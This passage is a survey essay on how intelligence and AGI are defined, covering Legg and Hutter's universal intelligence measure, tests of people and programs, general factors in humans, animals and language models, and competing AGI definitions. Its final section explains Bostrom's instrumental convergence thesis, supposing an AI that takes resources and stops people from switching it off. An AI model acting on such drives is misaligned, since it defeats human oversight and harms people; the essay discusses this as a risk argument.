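Legg and Hutter do not include people in this ranking. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, so they say people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

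Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that getting the lowest possible score on the scale is as hard as getting the highest, just as a student must know all the answers to get every true-or-false question wrong.

AIXI, which is at the top of the scale, would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition because its computing power is unlimited. Legg and Hutter consider it unnecessary, or even wrong, to include resource limits in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

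### An example with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits. A specialist does perfectly in the most complex one and earns nothing in the others. In every environment, a random agent earns 0.2 and a learner earns 0.5.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | |
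| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Random agent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0875 |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.219 |

The learner's score is 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16), or about 0.219. The formula rewards generality in the sense that the learner scores three and a half times as high as the specialist overall, despite being only half as good in environment C.

The specialist scores lower than the random agent, although it isn't designed to do badly, because it gets no reward outside environment C. A chess program might likewise get no reward outside chess if it kept repeating one useless move where random moves would sometimes succeed.

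If the weights of A and C are swapped, so that A has a weight of 1/16 and C a weight of 1/4, the specialist scores 0.25 and beats the learner, which still scores 0.219, even though the agents behave as before. Such a swap is possible because complexity depends on the computer that runs the programs.

### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a reference machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program. The rules of chess take a fairly long program on most such machines, but might take a single instruction on one with a built-in command for chess.

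Changing the machine lengthens a description by at most the length of a translation program, which the new machine can run first to simulate the old one. For many purposes this difference hardly matters, since an extra 20 bits is negligible in a description a million bits long. But in this formula each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

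Hibbard proved in 2009 that for any environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half the reward it earns in that environment. If the environment is chess, the universal ranking is just a ranking of chess players, and Deep Blue comes out near the top.

Hutter himself co-wrote the most damaging results. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer could follow, even "do nothing", one can choose a reference machine on which the policy scores as close as one likes to that machine's maximum.

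The proof uses a "dogmatic prior". A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to the possibilities before it has any evidence, and here it comes from the reference machine. One possible environment behaves like an ordinary one as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Suppose the machine gives 99% of the weight to this environment and 1% to ordinary ones, and that doing nothing yields an average reward of 0.05 in ordinary environments.

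- If the agent does nothing, it can expect 0.05, because the threatening environment pays the same as an ordinary one to an agent that obeys.
- If it does anything else, it can expect at most 0.01, because it earns zero in the threatening environment and never more than 1 in the others.

Doing nothing is therefore the best choice, even for AIXI. Experience does not correct the mistake, because as long as AIXI obeys, it observes the same things whether or not the threat is real. Similarly, someone who believes that leaving the house is fatal can stay indoors every day without seeing anything that contradicts the belief. AIXI would take the risk only if it expected less than about 0.01 from doing nothing, because it would then have little to lose.

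In this example, "do nothing" scores close to the maximum partly because the maximum is so low. But Leike and Hutter can also choose a scale on which an AIXI that uses an ordinary machine scores badly. They give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and an agent that happens to start differently scores close to 1.

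A bad prior does less harm to a predictor than to an agent. A program that predicts the next digit of a sequence sees the correct digit whatever it guessed, so it makes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because what counts as best depends on the machine.

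### Can we just use a natural machine?

An obvious reply is that nobody would use such a strange machine to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter say that the choice among natural machines makes little difference to how their simple agents rank, and they expect switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect on highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural.

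But nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. The physicist Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of probabilities for machines from how easily they can simulate one another, but found that no such set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from a standard machine. That leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it may not exclude enough. By Leike and Hutter's own estimates, a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 1% needs a translator of only 7 bits to run ordinary programs. A translator in the other direction mainly needs a description of the ordinary machine and of the favoured policy, and a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description.

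Even reasonable machines weight abilities differently. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) explain that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments made of lists, one resembling Prolog to logical rules, and a very simple machine to small mathematical puzzles. They also describe a complex machine with three-dimensional space and physics built in, which could weight each challenge by how likely it is in real life but would be much harder to develop.

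The reply still works fairly well when two agents differ greatly in range. A machine can put a narrow specialist above a capable learner only by concentrating the weight on the few environments that suit the specialist, and anyone who examines the machine could probably notice this. The reply is less helpful when both agents are capable but good at different things, because a small and natural change in the weights could reverse their order, just as a change to the points table could decide a close decathlon.

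### Why should simple environments count for more?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) raise a different objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on a machine. The two economists welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject giving simple environments extra weight. They argue that people disagree about what "simple" means, and that there is no serious reason to believe simpler environments are more likely to be real. Molecules combine into cells, and people into firms and nations, so the world contains complexity as well as simplicity. Machine-learning researchers have practical reasons to prefer simple models, such as better predictions on new data, but these reasons do not require the truth to be simple.

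The complaint about vagueness doesn't quite fit Legg and Hutter, whose notion of simplicity is exact once someone has chosen a machine. The lack of evidence that the world is simple is a bigger problem. They could answer that the weights are there to reward good guessing. They describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. By the thirteenth round, an intelligent player will have worked this out and will say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive, but only through luck.

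Legg and Hutter therefore want a measure that rewards sensible guesses on average, even if those guesses sometimes fail. This defence still relies on the belief that simple patterns usually continue, because otherwise it would not be sensible to expect them to. But nearly everyone acts on that belief, including people who doubt Occam's razor.

Some bias against complex environments is also unavoidable. There are finitely many programs of each length but infinitely many lengths, so if the weights add up to a finite total, the very long programs must together receive very little of it. However, the weight does not have to halve with every extra bit, and Dominitz and Manski could reasonably ask for a justification of that rate.

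Decision theorists can compare options without weights by ruling out any option if another is at least as good in every possible situation and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski use this rule as a first step, before any harder choices. But it cannot rank agents across all computable environments, so it cannot place a person above a thermostat. Leike and Hutter prove that it never rules out any agent, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other as soon as they diverge.

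So the formula's ranking comes from its weights. Because these weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorems, which average equally over all problems, do not apply to it. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that using the weights also means assuming that performance in different environments is comparable and adds up to a single quantity. Someone who thinks chess and beekeeping require separate abilities need not accept that assumption.

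### Testing programs

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, was an early practical test based on complexity. People or programs continue sequences of letters, as in many IQ tests, but each question has a calculated complexity. The sequence *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*. The sequence *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a complexity of 12 and continues with *g*, because it alternates between skipping forwards through the alphabet and going backwards from *z*. To make complexity computable, the test takes account of how long a program runs. Researchers are still working on such tests, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test that uses language models as a reference. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the original is that the test-taker watches and predicts but never has to act.

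Legg and Veness built a test that does require action. Its environments are programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands, plus one that Legg and Veness added for randomness. They generated the programs at random, which makes any particular short program more likely than any particular long one. In most of their tests, an agent faced 10,000 sampled programs. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond in a turn.

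Each program also had a second version in which every reward became a penalty of the same size, and every penalty a reward. A random agent therefore scores zero on average, as does any agent that ignores its rewards, because whatever it gains in one version it loses in the other. Deep Blue would play to win even if the environment rewarded it for losing, so it would score the same as the random agent on this test.

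With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents came out in the order that Legg and Veness expected:

1. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, had the highest score.
2. HLQ(λ), a learning program that adjusts its own learning rate, came next.
3. Q(λ), a similar program with a fixed learning rate, was third.
4. Q(0), a simpler version of Q(λ), was fourth.
5. Freq, which ignores its observations and usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, was fifth.
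6. The random agent came last, with zero.

MC-AIXI lost its lead on shorter runs because it learns slowly, but the other agents stayed in the same order. The results also changed little when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols that BF could use or swapped the order of observations and rewards.

This is some evidence that a natural machine gives a sensible ranking. BF was the first machine they tried, so they did not pick it for its results. But they tried only small variations of BF, and they describe the experiment as a single data point. The agents were also easy to rank, since several were improved versions of others. Comparing agents with different strengths would better test how much the machine matters.

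### Testing people

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same test to a program and to 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

Each test had seven exercises, played on small networks of three to nine cells. Two characters, called Good and Evil, moved around in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. Players could see both characters, but nobody told them which was which. They had to work this out, learn the patterns and collect as much reward as they could. The average reward per move could range from −1 to 1, and a random player would get about 0.

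| | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |

The difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.51). Both did worse on more complex patterns, and the effect was stronger for Q-learning. The researchers had given the program an advantage by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments and using the best.

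Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. They suspected that the problem was its choice of environments. Weights that favour simplicity produce mostly very simple patterns, which leave little room for social skills or for building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness suspect that the patterns were too random, which suits algorithms better than people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) later said the results suggest that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

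There is independent evidence that people have the wider range, so it isn't circular to reject the test because they didn't win. The same lecturers could have read a timetable, cooked dinner or learned a card game, and a table of expected rewards would have been useless for all three. The test didn't measure this range because it sampled only one family of small puzzles.

A stricter follower of Legg and Hutter could accept the result, since the two had already suggested that people might not score especially high. But universal intelligence would then be further from the everyday concept than it first appears. Carnap would allow the difference if the new concept were fruitful enough, though so far it has been more fruitful for proving theorems about ideal agents than for comparing real ones.

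### How researchers use the formula now

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report to which Legg and Hutter both contributed, uses the score to describe a continuum. AGI sits at roughly the level of the median person, artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies much further along, and AIXI is the theoretical endpoint. To qualify as ASI, a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it is superhuman only at Go.

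Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal", and nobody has calculated it for a language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with a model's design and training procedure, not the finished model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. Even then, the model might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks becomes very wide.

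For anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest limiting the set to tasks of current or future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI, but it would probably give a more useful score, since few people need to know how a machine would perform in a random BF program. Someone would then have to choose the tasks, though, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

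## Is general intelligence one property, and who has it?

A restrictive definition reserves "intelligent" for systems that can solve many kinds of problem. It is easier to defend if that breadth reflects a single real property rather than a set of unrelated skills. Psychologists have looked for such a property in test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others.

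### The common factor in human test scores

In people, scores on two different mental tests typically have a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor, usually called *g*. One way to find it is to combine each person's scores into a weighted total, choosing the weights so that the total captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share of variation it captures is:

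Share = [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*] / *k*

If ten tests have an average correlation of 0.45 with one another, a single factor accounts for about 50% of the variation in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 10%. Studies of people usually report 40 to 50%. The rest of the variation comes from narrower abilities, such as memory or spatial skill, and from the peculiarities of each test.

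The general factor is nearly the same whichever set of tests is used. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that the factors from different sets correlate at more than 0.95. The general factor also predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific abilities do, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017).

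It is much less clear that *g* is a single thing in the head. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, but in 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation that doesn't require one. If the mind consists of 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25, half of what each uses, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. According to a third theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help each other grow, as when a child who has learned to read can then learn history from books. All three theories predict a common factor, so finding one doesn't show which theory is right.

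### Is there a common factor in animals?

Burkart and colleagues start from the possibility that an animal's mind is just a collection of inherited, specialized abilities. For example, a digger wasp measures its burrow in a fixed sequence of steps and has to start over if interrupted. An animal with general intelligence could also deal with problems its ancestors never faced.

The best evidence for general intelligence in nonhuman animals comes from rodents. In mice, a common factor usually explains 30 to 40% of the variation across tasks such as learning a maze, telling smells apart and avoiding a shock. Mice that score highly on this factor also do better on reasoning tests, such as working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item means. In other species, the share ranges from 17% in a study of 68 border collies to 62% in a study of 53 rhesus macaques, though the macaque figure comes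 from only three tasks. Birds mostly show a common factor too, although *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* notes that song sparrows had two factors.

Results for chimpanzees conflict. A 2010 analysis of 106 chimpanzees found no single factor, but it also found none in 105 two-year-old children who took the same tests. A 2014 study of 99 chimpanzees, using slightly different tests, found one. Since the children presumably went on to develop the usual human abilities, the earlier result may be due more to the tests than to the chimpanzees.

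Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, are more sceptical. They collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185. This can be consistent with the rodent results, because the formula above shows that with six tests and a correlation of 0.185, a common factor still explains 32% of the variation. Small samples also exaggerate the share. One study of 16 New Zealand robins found a factor that explained 34% of the variation across six tasks, but six unrelated tasks would typically give about a third in a sample that small.

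*General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, points out that a common factor could also appear simply because all the tasks depend on the same mechanism, such as learning to associate a signal with food. The reasoning tests make this explanation less convincing for mice than for most other species. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, a reply to Burkart and colleagues, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a trait that evolution could act on.

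### Language models have a stronger one

Ilić and Gignac analysed public test results for 591 language models, collected in March 2024. The 12 tests covered subjects including mathematics, history, law, medicine and common sense. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure. Krakauer found an even stronger general factor in a much smaller sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also reports a general factor across 10 tests and 156 models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one among tests of creativity alone.

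| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies use different methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Ilić and Gignac think the factor is stronger in models than in people partly because models do not get tired or distracted, which makes their scores more reliable. The tests were also fairly similar, and none involved spatial skills, so Ilić and Gignac call their finding "artificial general ability" rather than AGI.

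Another explanation is that the factor mostly measures model size. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, in a group of children aged five to fifteen, the older ones would know more words, do harder sums and run faster, so a common factor would largely measure age. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor among language models appears to be a proxy for size. It disappears in a statistical model that takes size into account.

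Release dates have a similar effect because newer models are usually better. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. The factor was still strong, so progress over time explains only some of it.

Krakauer also thinks the factor is getting weaker. On a set of four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released after September 2024, when companies had begun training models to reason at length. Krakauer interprets this as growing specialisation, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. The drop could also have occurred because the later models were closer in overall ability, since a common factor explains less of the variation in a sample whose members have similar overall levels. Similarly, height makes less difference to how well people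 play basketball among professionals, who are nearly all tall, than among people in general.

Krakauer also argues for specialisation on the grounds that most of the correlations turn negative after the common factor is removed. That is mostly arithmetic, because subtracting each model's overall level makes its remaining scores add up to roughly zero. With five tests, the remaining correlations then have to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The two pairs of tests that are still positively correlated are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

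### What a common factor does not show

If some calculators in a box had failing circuits, those calculators would make more mistakes in addition, division and square roots alike, so one factor would explain nearly all the variation in the box's scores. Yet none of the calculators could do anything except arithmetic. A hundred identical copies of a brilliant polymath would all get the same scores, so there would be no common factor to find, although every copy could do many things.

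A common factor is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence in the sense of breadth. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* likewise argues that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one member is.

Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence requires success at novel goals, but they tie AGI to the common factor, *g*. On their account, AGI is a pattern of correlations rather than a level of ability, so a group of weak models could show it as clearly as a group of strong ones. Psychologists talk about people the same way, since *g* also appears among people with low scores. But someone who asks whether a machine has general intelligence usually wants to know how much it can do.

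A strong factor also doesn't guarantee that a system has all the abilities a person would expect. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a game in which a token is hidden in one of several boxes and moves to a new box each time the player finds it. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had tried. The models had a full record of their moves, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes as images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the same information also came as text. These models predate GPT-6, so the particular failures may be out of date, but a factor calculated from text tests alone would not have revealed them.

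A restrictive definition requires only that some systems can learn and solve a much wider range of problems than others, so it does not depend on *g*.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some researchers deny that even breadth of this kind should be called general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that true generality is impossible. They rely partly on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997. The theorems show that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods of search or prediction do equally well on average.

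Suppose you know whether it rained on Monday and Tuesday and want to predict Wednesday. There are eight possible sequences of dry and wet days. One forecaster always predicts that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, and another always predicts the opposite.

| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry, dry | Right | Wrong |
| Dry, dry, wet | Wrong | Right |
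| Dry, wet, dry | Wrong | Right |
| Dry, wet, wet | Right | Wrong |
| Wet, dry, dry | Right | Wrong |
| Wet, dry, wet | Wrong | Right |
| Wet, wet, dry | Wrong | Right |
| Wet, wet, wet | Right | Wrong |

Each forecaster is right four times out of eight. No rule could do better, because each combination of Monday and Tuesday weather is followed by a dry Wednesday in one sequence and a wet Wednesday in the other.

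But suppose the weather never changes more than once in three days. That rules out "dry, wet, dry" and "wet, dry, wet". The first forecaster is right in four of the remaining six cases, and the second in only two. The first forecaster's rule is better in any world where weather tends to persist.

The theorems have little bearing on such a world because most of the problems they count have no pattern. A 30-day month has about a billion possible sequences of dry and wet days, and only 8,180 of them have three changes or fewer. No system could learn anything from the past in a typical one of these sequences. In our world, by contrast, objects persist, causes have regular effects and the same mathematics works for bridges and bank loans. A method that exploits these regularities can be useful for a huge range of problems, even though it would do no better than guessing on average across all conceivable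 problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This would be decisive if every task needed separate training, but someone who learns to read does not have to learn again for recipes, contracts and road signs. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but add that it can also hurt when their demands conflict. Such conflicts are a good reason to expect a specialist to beat a generalist with the same resources at the specialist's own task, but they do not show that generalists are impossible.

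### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people have general intelligence. In their view, we evolved to survive in the physical world and are good at what that required, such as walking, seeing and planning. We don't notice the abilities we lack. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is far worse at chess than programs that are not especially hard to write, and we call him good only because we compare him with other people. Bats can navigate by echoes, which we can hardly do at all.

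When LeCun made a similar argument in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the theoretical computer that can carry out any computation, because the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

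They are right that this standard is too generous. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person checking one position a second would need more than six years to examine that many, and nobody would call that playing chess at Deep Blue's level. The standard would also count almost any computer as general, even one that ran only a chess program.

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a better defence in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface. Neither animal can do what the other does, but people have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Our ancestors rarely had to build anything harder than a spear, so evolution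 can't have given us a special instinct for building aircraft or submarines.

Nobody could build a submarine alone, so the example arguably gives individuals credit for the work of many generations. But a million falcons could not build one either, and the people who did the work each learned something that their ancestors had never needed. If tools count towards human abilities, they should also count towards an AI system's, so a language model that writes and runs a strong chess program would be good at chess.

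Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree and measure it by how much a system can learn. They compare two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could help plan a new street. They admit they cannot define generality formally, because nobody has a satisfactory way to count environments and challenges.

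The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of impressive things, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can't learn everything. They disagree mostly about whether "general" has to mean "universal". It usually doesn't, as with a general hospital, which treats many kinds of illness but sends some patients elsewhere.

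### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system with SAI could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure SAI by how fast a system learns. This is close to Chollet's definition, but SAI doesn't use people as the standard.

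Goldfeder and colleagues expect progress to come from specialised systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers concentrated on one scientific problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one system could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialised systems could. Some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network, and the researchers see this as specialisation inside an apparently general system.

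This is reasonable engineering advice but an odd argument against generality. A system that could learn to beat us at everything we do would be more general than any person. AlphaFold is a specialist, but the people who built it had not evolved to study proteins, so the example shows the value of general learners as well as specialists. If an AI system could build its own specialists, as its human designers do, we would not have to choose between generality and specialization.

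SAI also has a problem that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI partly because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. But measuring learning speed, as SAI does, also requires choosing tasks, because a system might learn games quickly and housework slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the choice to tasks with "utility" and deliberately leave that term undefined.

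### Breadth that does not reduce to one number

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists but deny that it puts everything on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Under their "nonlinear model," there is no correct way to list all the goals and environments and decide how much each one counts. A machine might score 3.56 on one scoring system and get a very different result on another that is equally plausible.

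This matters for the common picture in which AI climbs from narrow systems to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes some AI systems as "savants". A savant system greatly exceeds people in some respects and falls well below them in others. Chatbots, for example, had read far more than any person could at a time when they still struggled to count. Schneider warns that AI might never go through a stage at which it resembles a normal adult, so anyone waiting for that stage as a warning of superintelligence could miss it. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to how others have used the word "savant".)

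Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the abilities of such systems "strange intelligence" and conclude that a single ridiculous mistake shows only that a system has a blind spot. For example, researchers have made tiny changes to photographs, invisible to people, that cause image-recognition programs to name the wrong object. Critics often take this as proof that the programs understand nothing, but optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany a high score in a person.

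How much a single number leaves out depends on the systems being compared. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses a great deal of information when abilities are only weakly correlated. Among the language models that Ilić and Gignac studied, the correlations were strong, so an overall score was a decent guide to which model was better at most things. There is no similar evidence for comparisons between a language model, a person and an octopus, and the nonlinear model is most persuasive for comparisons of that kind.

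As with Legg and Hutter's formula, the choice of weights matters little when one system has a much wider range than another. The model therefore mainly rules out exact rankings of systems with different strengths.

### Which AI systems count as AGI?

Most definitions of AGI still set a threshold, but in different places. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance and breadth separately. Its performance levels are emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (at least the top 10% of skilled adults), virtuoso (at least the top 1%) and superhuman. Each level applies to both narrow and general systems, so Deep Blue could be a virtuoso at chess without being AGI at all. The framework classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI.

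Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a percentage score for AGI in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score gives equal weight to ten abilities from the most widely accepted theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

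An average like this can hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, which sounds nearly human, but an employee who forgot each day's work by the next morning would be less than 90% as useful as other people.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already had human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree, saying language alone is not enough. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

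OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In September 2026, the company declared that the AGI era had begun, citing its new model GPT-6 Astra. Astra is a useful test case because it is capable enough to make the differences between the definitions obvious.

| Definition | What it requires | How GPT-6 Astra fares |
|---|---|---|
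| Levels of AGI | Broad ability, graded against skilled adults | Probably at least competent; the exact level depends on which tasks count |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities, with equal weight | At most 90% if it cannot store lasting memories |
| Chen and colleagues in *Nature* | Human-level intelligence | Qualifies, since weaker models already did |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Doubtful if physical work counts; a stronger case if only computer work does |
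| Goldfeder and colleagues (SAI) | Ability to learn to beat people at any human task | Does not qualify without physical skills |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | No threshold | Very broad, with an unfamiliar mix of strengths |

The judgements in the last column are not official scores, but applications of the definitions to what Astra can do. Its near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence for meeting the first definition, under which a general system should be able to learn new skills. It is little evidence for meeting the second, because someone can work out a new game very well and still have no lasting memory of it.

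These verdicts differ because the definitions use different criteria: physical skills, lasting memory, paid work and the speed of learning. None depends on a disagreement about how well Astra plays games or writes software.

### Who decides which tasks count?

Critics argue that such choices reflect values as well as facts. A definition based on economically valuable work counts childcare by a nanny but not by a parent. Giving ten abilities 10% each treats hearing as equal in importance to mathematics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that human-level standards favour the skills we happen to value and play down those we lack. They point out that nobody defines AGI as matching an ape, although apes presumably have general intelligence too.

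Superhuman abilities raise the same problem. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (2024) asks whether a machine should get extra credit for translating hundreds of languages in seconds, which no person could do or would need to do. With extra credit, a machine might make up for poor judgement by adding languages, but without it, the definition ignores some of the most useful things that machines can do.

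A definition that depends on value choices can still be useful. Economists who build a price index have to decide how much bread and rent should count, and people with different budgets could reasonably want different weights. The index still measures something real, and economists can publish the weights so that others can check whether they suit a particular purpose. A company that announces AGI could likewise list the tasks it counted and the people it used for comparison. An employer could then see whether the list included bookkeeping, and a hospital could see whether the system was compared with doctors or with the general public.

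## Which meaning of intelligence does the argument for AI catastrophe need?

A company or a hospital can choose whichever definition of AGI suits its purpose. An argument is less flexible, because its key words must keep the same meaning from start to finish. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the standard argument for AI catastrophe breaks this rule by using "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as follows:

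1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis shows how intelligent an agent is and the other shows what it ultimately wants, Bostrom thinks nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. A highly intelligent AI could want only to count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

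Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His 2012 paper defines intelligence as roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", which he explains as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The first definition seems to include moral reasoning, since ethics is a domain that interests people, but the second doesn't, because someone can plan equally well for good and bad ends.

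### Why a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis explains how an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi could become a threat. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists five: surviving, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The AI could calculate more digits if it had more computers, and none if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering.

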